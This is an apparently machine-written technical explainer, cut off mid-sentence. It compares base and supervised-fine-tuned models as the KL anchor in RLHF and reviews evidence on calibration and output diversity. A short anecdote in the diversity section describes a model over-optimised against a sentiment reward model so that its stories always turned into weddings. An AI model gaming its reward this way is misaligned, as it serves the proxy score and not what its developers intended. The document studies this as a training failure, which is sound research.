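# Base or fine-tuned model as the KL anchor: effects on calibration and output diversity

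## Base models, fine-tuned models and the KL anchor

In preference optimisation, developers train a language model to produce responses that people prefer. They usually add a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, to help the model retain what it learned earlier. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this reference the "anchor policy", shortened here to "anchor". The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

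The natural candidates for the anchor are the base model and the SFT model. The base model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text collection. The SFT model is a base model that developers have trained further, by supervised fine-tuning, to imitate chosen example responses.

The choice of anchor might affect calibration and output diversity. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent probability should be correct. Its output diversity is how much its responses to the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning, across repeated samples. Base models have a reputation for good calibration and diverse output that tuned models don't share, which raises the question of whether a different anchor would preserve these properties.

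### From base model to tuned model

A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which would be a reasonable continuation if the request appeared on a web page of writing exercises.

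Supervised fine-tuning addresses the problem with demonstrations. For the InstructGPT models, contractors wrote the desired responses for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of those responses token by token.

Preference optimisation uses people's judgments of responses instead of demonstrations. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score each response, so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a rater prefers the first response to the second. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model (the "policy") to earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same KL-regularised objective to preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement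 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists one further method, verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks the answer.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes samples from the stages for a single input, a news article about the solar-powered plane Solar Impulse 2 followed by the cue "TL;DR:".

- The base model, a version of GPT-2, wrote one sentence: bad weather had kept "the plane" in China for two weeks. It left the plane unnamed.
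- After supervised fine-tuning on news summaries, the model named the plane and gave the weather, the date and place of departure, and the purpose of the flight, in three short sentences much like a newspaper's own bullet points.
- Reinforcement learning on top of that produced a longer summary with more particulars: two and a half weeks on the ground, the round-the-world attempt without fuel, one of the pilots by name, the leg already flown through Oman.

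These single random samples illustrate how every stage moves probability from some acceptable summaries to others, but they don't prove anything about the stages. The question is what happens to the summaries that lose probability.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the penalty

Suppose the prompt is "Name a season", which has four equally good answers. Suppose also that a base model gives each answer a probability of 25 percent, while an SFT model gives summer 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each.

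Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The base model's entropy is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. The SFT model's is 0.24 bits. KL divergence compares two distributions over the same answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is 1.76 bits from the SFT model to the base model and 2.99 bits from the base model to the SFT model. The second figure is larger because the base model, whose distribution is more even, often produces answers to which the SFT model assigns very low probability.

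In RLHF the policy $\pi$ takes the first place and the anchor the second. Training maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response and r the reward. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily drift from the anchor is penalized relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the anchor. Training code estimates the KL term from a response sampled from the policy, rather than summing over every possible response. For each token, it subtracts the log-probability under the anchor from the log-probability under the policy.

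In the season example, with the base model as the anchor, the objective's KL penalty is zero for a policy that outputs all four seasons equally often and 1.76β for one that outputs "summer" 97 percent of the time. With the SFT model as the anchor, the penalties are 2.99β and zero, respectively. If raters like all four answers equally, which policy scores higher depends only on the anchor.

Preserving diversity was one of the early reasons for the KL penalty. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small networks to compose melodies. A network trained only on existing tunes produced melodies that wandered. Rules of music theory made a useful reward, but nobody could write a reward that captured what makes a melody good. Earlier work had let reinforcement learning overwrite the trained network. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy and penalised divergence from it,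 to retain what the network had learned from data and keep its samples varied.

Their derivation contains a point that bears directly on the choice of anchor. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y)\right]$$

The first part is a bonus for entropy. The second rewards responses to which the anchor assigns high probability. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy always makes the same choice in a given context. The bonus doesn't depend on the anchor, so even a narrow SFT anchor comes with some pressure towards variety, and the choice of anchor has an effect only through the likelihood term.

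Later work on language models kept the entropy motive and added another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the KL term to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and to keep its outputs near those the reward model was trained on. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and it may give high scores to gibberish that is far from its training data. The second purpose may favour an SFT anchor, since the outputs compared to train reward models often come from SFT models, as most of InstructGPT's did.

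### The anchor and the starting point

The starting point is the model whose weights training begins from. It does not appear in the objective. The optimal policy depends on the anchor, the reward and β, and a perfect optimiser would reach that policy from any reasonable starting point.

Real training stops well short of the optimal policy. The policy learns from its own samples, so a response that the starting point almost never produces may never earn a reward. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in one small case where they could compute the reward exactly. After two million training samples, the length of their main experiments, a significant gap remained between the policy's reward and the best attainable at the same KL. Much longer training largely closed the gap. In a run of ordinary length, then, the starting point affects the final policy separately from the KL anchor.

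Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, describe the reference as usually both the SFT policy and the starting point for optimisation. So if a tuned model's outputs are as narrow as its SFT parent's, it is hard to tell why. The KL penalty may have kept the model close to that parent, or training may not have moved it far.

In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trained by reinforcement learning directly from GPT-2 copied whole sentences from news articles 98 percent of the time, while the one that started from the supervised model did so 30 percent of the time. Their recipe starts the policy as a copy of the anchor, so the anchor presumably changed along with the starting point, and these figures don't show which of the two caused the difference.

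The KL anchor does not have to be the model that training starts from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a penalty measured against the first policy with one measured against the policy from the previous round of training, and notes that the moving reference effectively weakens the constraint. A developer could also start from an SFT model, which already follows instructions, and anchor to the base model. The divergence would then be positive before the first update, and the penalty would pull the policy back towards the base model from the start.

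### The customary anchor, and InstructGPT's second pull

Anchoring to the base model predates the current practice of anchoring to a fine-tuned one. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues anchored to GPT-2 with its sampling temperature lowered to 0.5 or 0.7, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens. Stiennon and colleagues switched to an SFT model a year later, and InstructGPT did the same in 2022. Fine-tuned anchors are still common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reference as "often the SFT model", and Lambert writes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

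InstructGPT used the same SFT model as starting point and anchor, with β = 0.02. Reinforcement learning then lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, among them the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathrm{pretraining\ text}}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

The pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, with γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. It acts as a second pull towards the base distribution, because maximising the likelihood of a body of text is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. The ordinary penalty uses the reverse order. It grows when the policy produces text to which the anchor assigns low probability, whereas the pretraining term penalises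 the policy when it stops giving probability to things that real text contains. However, the pretraining term applies to text such as web documents, and only indirectly to answers to users' prompts.

The same researchers also removed the pretraining term on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, made base GPT-3 the anchor, and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply. They report that replacing the SFT anchor with GPT-3 "gives similar results". This suggests that a base anchor does little to help reading comprehension, but the experiment measured only benchmark scores and reward, not calibration or diversity.

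Their bias tests do provide limited evidence about entropy. Each item pairs two sentences that differ in a pronoun (Winogender) or in the social group they suggest (CrowS-Pairs), and the score is the entropy of the model's choice between them, which is at most 1 bit. The figures are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without an instruction to be respectful.

| Model | Winogender, no instruction | Winogender, respectful | CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | CrowS-Pairs, respectful |
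|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| SFT | 0.503 | 0.479 | 0.241 | 0.204 |
| RLHF | 0.618 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.270 |
| RLHF with pretraining term | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.413 | 0.243 |

The SFT model is the most lopsided in every column. The pretraining term brings entropy back almost exactly to the base model's level when there is no instruction, but entropy stays below that level with the instruction. Choosing between two given sentences is very different from producing diverse free writing.

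RLHF with an SFT anchor surprisingly comes out above the SFT model in the table, probably because the anchor was a different SFT model, as the appendix shows. The SFT model in the table trained for 16 epochs (passes through the demonstrations) because raters liked the result better, even though its fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one. The anchor trained for two epochs, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. InstructGPT's anchor was thus less heavily fine-tuned than "the SFT model" suggests, and two models with that label can differ a good deal.

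Anthropic's early assistant models were anchored to a model much nearer to a base model than InstructGPT's anchor was. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did no supervised training on demonstrations. They gave a base model a prompt that elicits helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, recorded its next-token probabilities, and trained models to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. They call this context distillation and compare it to simple prompting. The resulting model was both the starting point and the anchor. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) groups Claude with InstructGPT as a case of anchoring to an SFT model, but the 2022 account does not support this, at least for the models it covers.

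Yet the anchor can have had very little effect in those runs. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the total penalty below 0.1 on the reward scale. A gap of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to a predicted 52.5 percent chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues also observed that RLHF tends to lower the policy's entropy, and deployed several snapshots at once to keep their data varied.

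### The argument for a base-model anchor

Cha and Cho complain that researchers have studied how to regularise but have seldom asked which model to anchor to. The argument for the base model has four premises.

1. **Base models are calibrated and varied.** If they are not, there is nothing to preserve.
2. **SFT models have already lost much of this.** If the loss comes later, during preference optimisation, an SFT anchor protects the two properties as well as a base anchor would. The InstructGPT entropies favour the premise, for one narrow kind of choice.
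3. **A KL-regularised policy inherits its anchor's properties.** Cha and Cho defend a version of this for anchors that are compressed copies of larger models. As the anchor's probability for a response approaches zero, the penalty for producing that response grows without limit, so what the anchor lacks the policy will struggle to acquire. That argument concerns missing responses. Calibration is a different kind of property, and it needs an argument of its own.
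4. **So changing the anchor changes what survives in practice.** This requires a β large enough to count against the reward, and enough training for the anchor to prevail over the starting point. Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001 probably fails the requirement on β, and a run without a KL penalty has no anchor to change.

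## Calibration before and after fine-tuning

On multiple-choice questions, it is roughly true that base models are calibrated and that SFT models have already lost much of that calibration. But estimates of the loss range from negligible to very large, and the training stage that causes it differs between models.

### Measuring calibration

Few answers in a test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers who measure calibration sort answers into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of the N answers that fall in each bin $B_m$:

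$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 2/3 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. Because the model is never underconfident, this equals its average confidence (71.5 percent) minus its overall accuracy (61 percent). If it gave every answer 100 percent confidence, its ECE would equal its error rate, 0.39, which is the maximum for an overconfident model with the same accuracy.

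A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, if it gave 61 percent confidence to each of 100 answers and 61 were right, its ECE would be zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) discusses two measures that help. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and its expected value is lowest when confidence matches the true frequencies. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It depends only on the ranking, so raising every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it.

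Researchers also mean different things by "confidence". On a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure is the probability the model assigns to the token A, B, C or D. Some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so researchers ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer comes up. For a one-token answer sampled without adjusting the model's probabilities, this frequency estimates the token probability. For longer answers, researchers have to decide which wordings count as the same answer. Ten samples are also too few to distinguish a probability of 99 percent from one of 100 percent.

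Answer frequencies also depend on the wording of the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six samples from one wording with one sample from each of six paraphrases. Sampling across paraphrases better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model, which then writes an answer such as "80 percent" or "very likely". Users see this stated confidence, and it can be well calibrated where token probabilities are poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

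### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Pretraining minimises log loss (also called cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise. A model that gives A probability p has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At p = 0.95 it rises to 0.93, because each B now adds a large loss. With a reward of one point per right answer, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

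*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a version of the argument for whole responses. Take the set U of responses to which the model gives more than a certain threshold probability (one divided by the number of possible erroneous responses). Multiply all their probabilities by a factor s, then rescale so that everything sums to one. If $\hat p(U)$ is the model's total probability for the set and $p(U)$ is how often the set occurs in the training distribution, the expected loss is

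$$L(s)=-p(U)\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(U)+1-\hat p(U)\bigr)+\text{constant}$$

and its slope at s = 1 is $\hat p(U)-p(U)$. If the slope isn't zero, then nudging s up or down would lower the loss. So if training has reached a local minimum, and the model is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling, its total probability for the set must be about right.

This is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE, since it covers a single threshold while ECE measures calibration at every level of confidence. It also concerns how often a response occurs in the training data, which matches how often the response is true only when the data are reliable on that point, as they probably are for exam questions followed by answers. It does not cover a model that developers later train with a different objective.

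*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that simple adjustments after training can calibrate any predictor and also lower its log loss. Because this improvement is so simple, more training on log loss ought to reduce a model's miscalibration.

SFT also uses log loss, so by this argument an SFT model should end up calibrated too, but on the distribution of the demonstrations.

### The evidence from 2022 and 2023

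*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did much to establish base models' reputation for good calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including some designed to mislead. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

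Calibration depended heavily on the format. The model had to see the lettered options before choosing, or its probability would be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt calibration. When the researchers asked a model whether an answer it had sampled was true, without giving it solved examples, the probabilities clustered around 50 percent and were poorly calibrated. The first premise is safe for a large model choosing between visible options, but much less so elsewhere.

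OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the log-probability that GPT-4 gave to each of A, B, C and D. It binned these values and plotted the accuracy in each bin, separately for the base and post-trained models. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated" and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

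GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed after RLHF, going from 73.7 percent for the base model to 74.0 percent for the RLHF model, according to an appendix of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. If its accuracy on MMLU also barely changed, the calibration loss came from a change in confidence.

The figure compares only the start and end of fine-tuning, with no measurement of an intermediate SFT model, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF, though it is often used as evidence against it. OpenAI discloses that it used RLHF and mentions some additional SFT data for safety, but it withholds the training method, and the report doesn't identify the KL anchor. If SFT did most of the damage to calibration, a KL penalty towards the SFT model would have helped to preserve that damage.

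In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with the RLHF recipe of Bai and colleagues, which skips SFT. The model's calibration looked very poor, so reinforcement learning can evidently damage calibration without SFT. One temperature adjustment, the same for three different evaluations, largely fixed the problem. The recipe used a near-base anchor but applied almost no KL penalty, so this result is little evidence of how a base anchor would affect calibration with a larger KL coefficient.

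Users of the leading chat models in 2023 had a more practical problem, since they often couldn't see token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. For each question they compared two kinds of confidence, the frequency of the commonest answer over ten samples and the probability that the model stated when asked. These are GPT-4's ECEs on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

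| Source of confidence | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency over ten samples | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.056 | 0.198 |

On SciQ, having the model state a number helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from making it list alternatives first. The closed models had no public base versions, so the experiment couldn't show whether this ability came from pretraining or from later training.

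### Base and tuned pairs, 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons rely on open-weight models, for which developers publish both base and tuned versions. Researchers have few other sources of calibration data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, and the fine-tuned models between 0.33 and 0.66. Gemma 3 12B's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science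 questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the conversation format causes tuned models' overconfidence. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only with a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero et al. tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, running each tuned model both with the template and with the base model's plain prompt. The last column shows the tuned model's error rate with the template, which is the largest calibration error that overconfidence could produce.

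| Model | Base ECE | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Tuning added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. The increase from tuning ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma.

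Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the difficulty of the tests. Tuned Gemma models are almost always nearly certain of their answers, so their ECE is close to their error rate. Gemma 3 27B gets about a quarter of MMLU questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.25. On MMLU-Pro it gets 52 percent wrong and has an ECE of 0.48. The model is about equally confident on both tests but makes more errors on the harder one. Comparing raw ECEs across benchmarks is therefore a bad way to compare tuning methods.

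Dividing ECE by the error rate removes most of this effect, but the model families still differ. The ratio is about 0.9 or higher for the tuned Gemma models with at least 4 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is between about 0.4 and 0.55 across MMLU, GPQA and a set of hard reasoning tasks that Hu and colleagues also used. Something in the training recipes must account for the difference, but comparing the developers' published pairs isn't enough to identify it.

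Researchers also define ECE differently, with some scoring only the model's top answer and others scoring the probability of every option. With four options and a nearly certain model, scoring every option cuts the ECE in half, because the options with almost no probability dilute the average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four, but their Brier score of 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B at 58 percent accuracy is too high for that method. They presumably scored only the top answer, and if so, this difference doesn't explain the gap between the two studies.

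### How much is lost during SFT

Like the GPT-4 figure, these pairs include only the base model and the final model, and "tuned" covers everything the developer did after pretraining. To test whether an SFT anchor is already miscalibrated, researchers need models whose only post-training was SFT.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained such models from three base models, using two public demonstration sets, OpenHermes and a Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives ECEs on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The columns marked "smoothed" show models trained with label smoothing, which changes the SFT loss.

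| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Every model lost calibration after SFT alone, without any preference optimisation, which supports the second premise. But Mistral's loss was tiny, and SFT doesn't always make calibration worse. On a harder multilingual test, base Mistral and base Llama were both poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.150 and 0.143, and SFT lowered Mistral's to about 0.13.

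The choice of demonstrations also affects calibration. In an earlier set of SFT-only runs, reported in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), Llama 3 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after the Tulu 3 mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that fine-tuning on Alpaca was especially harmful to calibration. A GPT model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 seed tasks, and many of the examples are similar. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and of demonstrations written by volunteers. The volunteers' data did less harm, and after one epoch it improved calibration on MMLU. Further epochs worsened calibration in almost every run. Training only a small set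 of added weights, a method called LoRA, kept the drift in calibration very small.

These findings suggest why training on log loss can still leave a model overconfident. A demonstration set is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and training usually passes over it several times. The model can keep lowering its loss on familiar examples by raising the probability of the demonstrated tokens towards 100 percent, and this certainty carries over to questions where it isn't justified. If so, an SFT anchor's calibration depends heavily on the number of epochs, and InstructGPT's lightly trained anchor should have been better calibrated than the SFT model that raters preferred, although Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure this.

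Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a more formal explanation. They treat exam questions as lying outside the distribution of the demonstrations and borrow an upper bound on calibration error for such questions. The bound loosens as the model's internal features become more redundant, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes them less diverse. But a looser bound shows only that calibration may get worse, and this one assumes that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution. The overfitting account is simpler and fits the epoch-by-epoch results directly.

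SFT can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further by SFT, by reinforcement learning and by DPO, using identical data from seven benchmark tasks and questions about whether an answer was right. SFT made the model's confidence well calibrated again. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem. The log-loss argument applies to this experiment because the demonstrations came from the same tasks as the test, whereas an ordinary SFT anchor is trained on demonstrations from chat.

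Label smoothing attacks the problem inside the SFT loss. Ordinary SFT treats the demonstrated token as the only right answer. Label smoothing takes away a small share α of that target and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. With α = 0.1, the best probability for a demonstrated token is about 90 percent, so the model gains nothing by going to 100. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi)$$

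where u is the uniform distribution. This is a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, although the reference knows nothing about language and the divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It almost erased the SFT loss in the 42-language test, at almost no cost in accuracy. It helped less for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute to large vocabularies combined with small internal representations. A developer who smooths the SFT stage could end up with an SFT anchor about as well calibrated as the base model, at least on tests like these, and the second premise would then fail.

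The effect of preference optimisation after SFT is less clear. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF on their Alpaca model for three epochs and saw no significant further loss of calibration, but they used LoRA, which had also limited the damage during SFT. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares SFT models with versions trained further by PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, using confidence that the models state in words. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, its ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.068 on SciQ and rose from 0.861 to 0.884 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With written-out reasoning, its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because it made fewer errors. Its error rate fell from 0.45 to 0.26, nearly matching the ECE, so the model was almost always certain both before and after.

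Neither result contradicts Kadavath and colleagues, whose model was still largely calibrated when reinforcement learning began. An SFT model that is already overconfident starts reinforcement learning with less calibration to lose.

### Choices or beliefs

Measuring calibration from token probabilities assumes that they are the model's estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. That may not hold for a tuned model. Suppose a model has evidence that makes A 80 percent likely and B 20 percent likely. For a user who wants one answer, the best policy is to answer A every time, which will be right 80 percent of the time. Answering A on 80 percent of attempts and B on the rest will be right only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Preference optimisation rewards good responses, so it should push the probability of A towards 100 percent. The model would then look very badly calibrated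 in a plot, even though it may still represent A as 80 percent likely internally.

The incentive is real and fits the near-certain Gemma models well, but it doesn't explain the SFT results, because SFT doesn't reward picking the best answer. Its loss still favours probabilities that match what a demonstrator would write, so the model should be uncertain when the question is. After SFT, Gemma 2 2B had an accuracy of 37 percent and an ECE of 0.317, which means its predictions had simply become worse.

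If a tuned model retains its uncertainty, asking it to state its confidence should improve calibration, as it did for GPT-4. Results for newer open models are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage confidence in each of four options in turn. The base models were poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52, and the tuned models in their chat template were worse, with ECEs from 0.41 to 0.71. This test is harsher than the one Tian and colleagues used, since models must rate wrong options as well as their own best guess. Still, if tuning changed only how models express their uncertainty, asking directly for confidence shouldn't produce higher ECEs than before.

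The same researchers also put an identical answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the tuned model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. An estimate of whether an answer is right shouldn't depend on who gave it. One could extend the objection to this result, since outputting "true" is also a choice, but the supposed underlying belief would then be very hard to measure.

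The objection does identify a drawback of the base anchor for factual questions. An anchor that preserved calibrated token probabilities would also preserve the tendency to answer B 20 percent of the time when sampling. Developers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, but they then lose the output diversity that is the other reason to use a base anchor.

### What a temperature repair implies

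Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a base model gives four options 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and tuning raises these to the power 2.5 and rescales them, a form of sharpening that KL-regularised training can produce. The top option rises to 97.7 percent. Setting T = 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly, so tuning compressed the information about uncertainty without destroying it.

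Kadavath and colleagues found that this was roughly what had happened to their RLHF model, and they used T = 2.5 on all three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. One such distortion is sharpening some questions more than others. If tuning had raised the probabilities for a second question with the same starting values to the power 5, T = 2.5 would bring its top option down only to 94 percent. Temperature also can't help when tuning has changed which option comes first, because it never alters the order of the options within a question.

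Tian and colleagues had less success with temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature to GPT-4's answer frequencies lowered the ECE from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA. The method is partly responsible, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 100 percent and no temperature can change it. GPT-4's hidden token probabilities might have responded better. Scaling worked much better on the confidence that GPT-4 stated for a single guess, lowering the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.156.

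Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled examples from each task and can't improve accuracy or the quality of open-ended writing. They prefer to merge the tuned model's weights with the base model's. But if someone only needs trustworthy probabilities on multiple-choice questions, fitting a single temperature after training takes far less compute than repeating preference optimisation with another anchor. On calibration alone, there is a good case for a base anchor only where a single temperature isn't enough, because tuning has sharpened the model's probabilities much more on some questions than others or changed how it ranks the answers.

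## Output diversity before and after fine-tuning

Calibration applies to questions with right answers, but many prompts have thousands of acceptable responses. For these prompts, the first premise is that base models give more varied responses than fine-tuned ones. Most measurements support this, and the difference is often large. But "diversity" has several meanings, fine-tuning affects some kinds much more than others, and much of a base model's variety comes from mistakes.

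### Four kinds of variety

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) retells an anecdote from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The model's stories then ended up at a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

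Stories that all end in a wedding could still differ a lot before the ending. One might follow a sailor home from sea and another a detective through a murder case, each in its own words. Whether this counts as diverse output depends on the measure.

| What varies | Typical measure | The wedding stories |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Entropy of the model's probabilities at each step | Possibly as varied as ordinary fiction |
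| Wording | Share of distinct word pairs, or overlap between responses | Varied |
| Meaning | Number of clusters of similar responses, or entropy of labels such as "setting" and "ending" | Identical endings |
| Match to a stated distribution | Distance between requested and actual frequencies | Poor, if the user wanted half the stories to end sadly |

A model can lose variety of meaning without losing any entropy. Let Y be a response and Z its meaning, which here is just the way the story ends. Then

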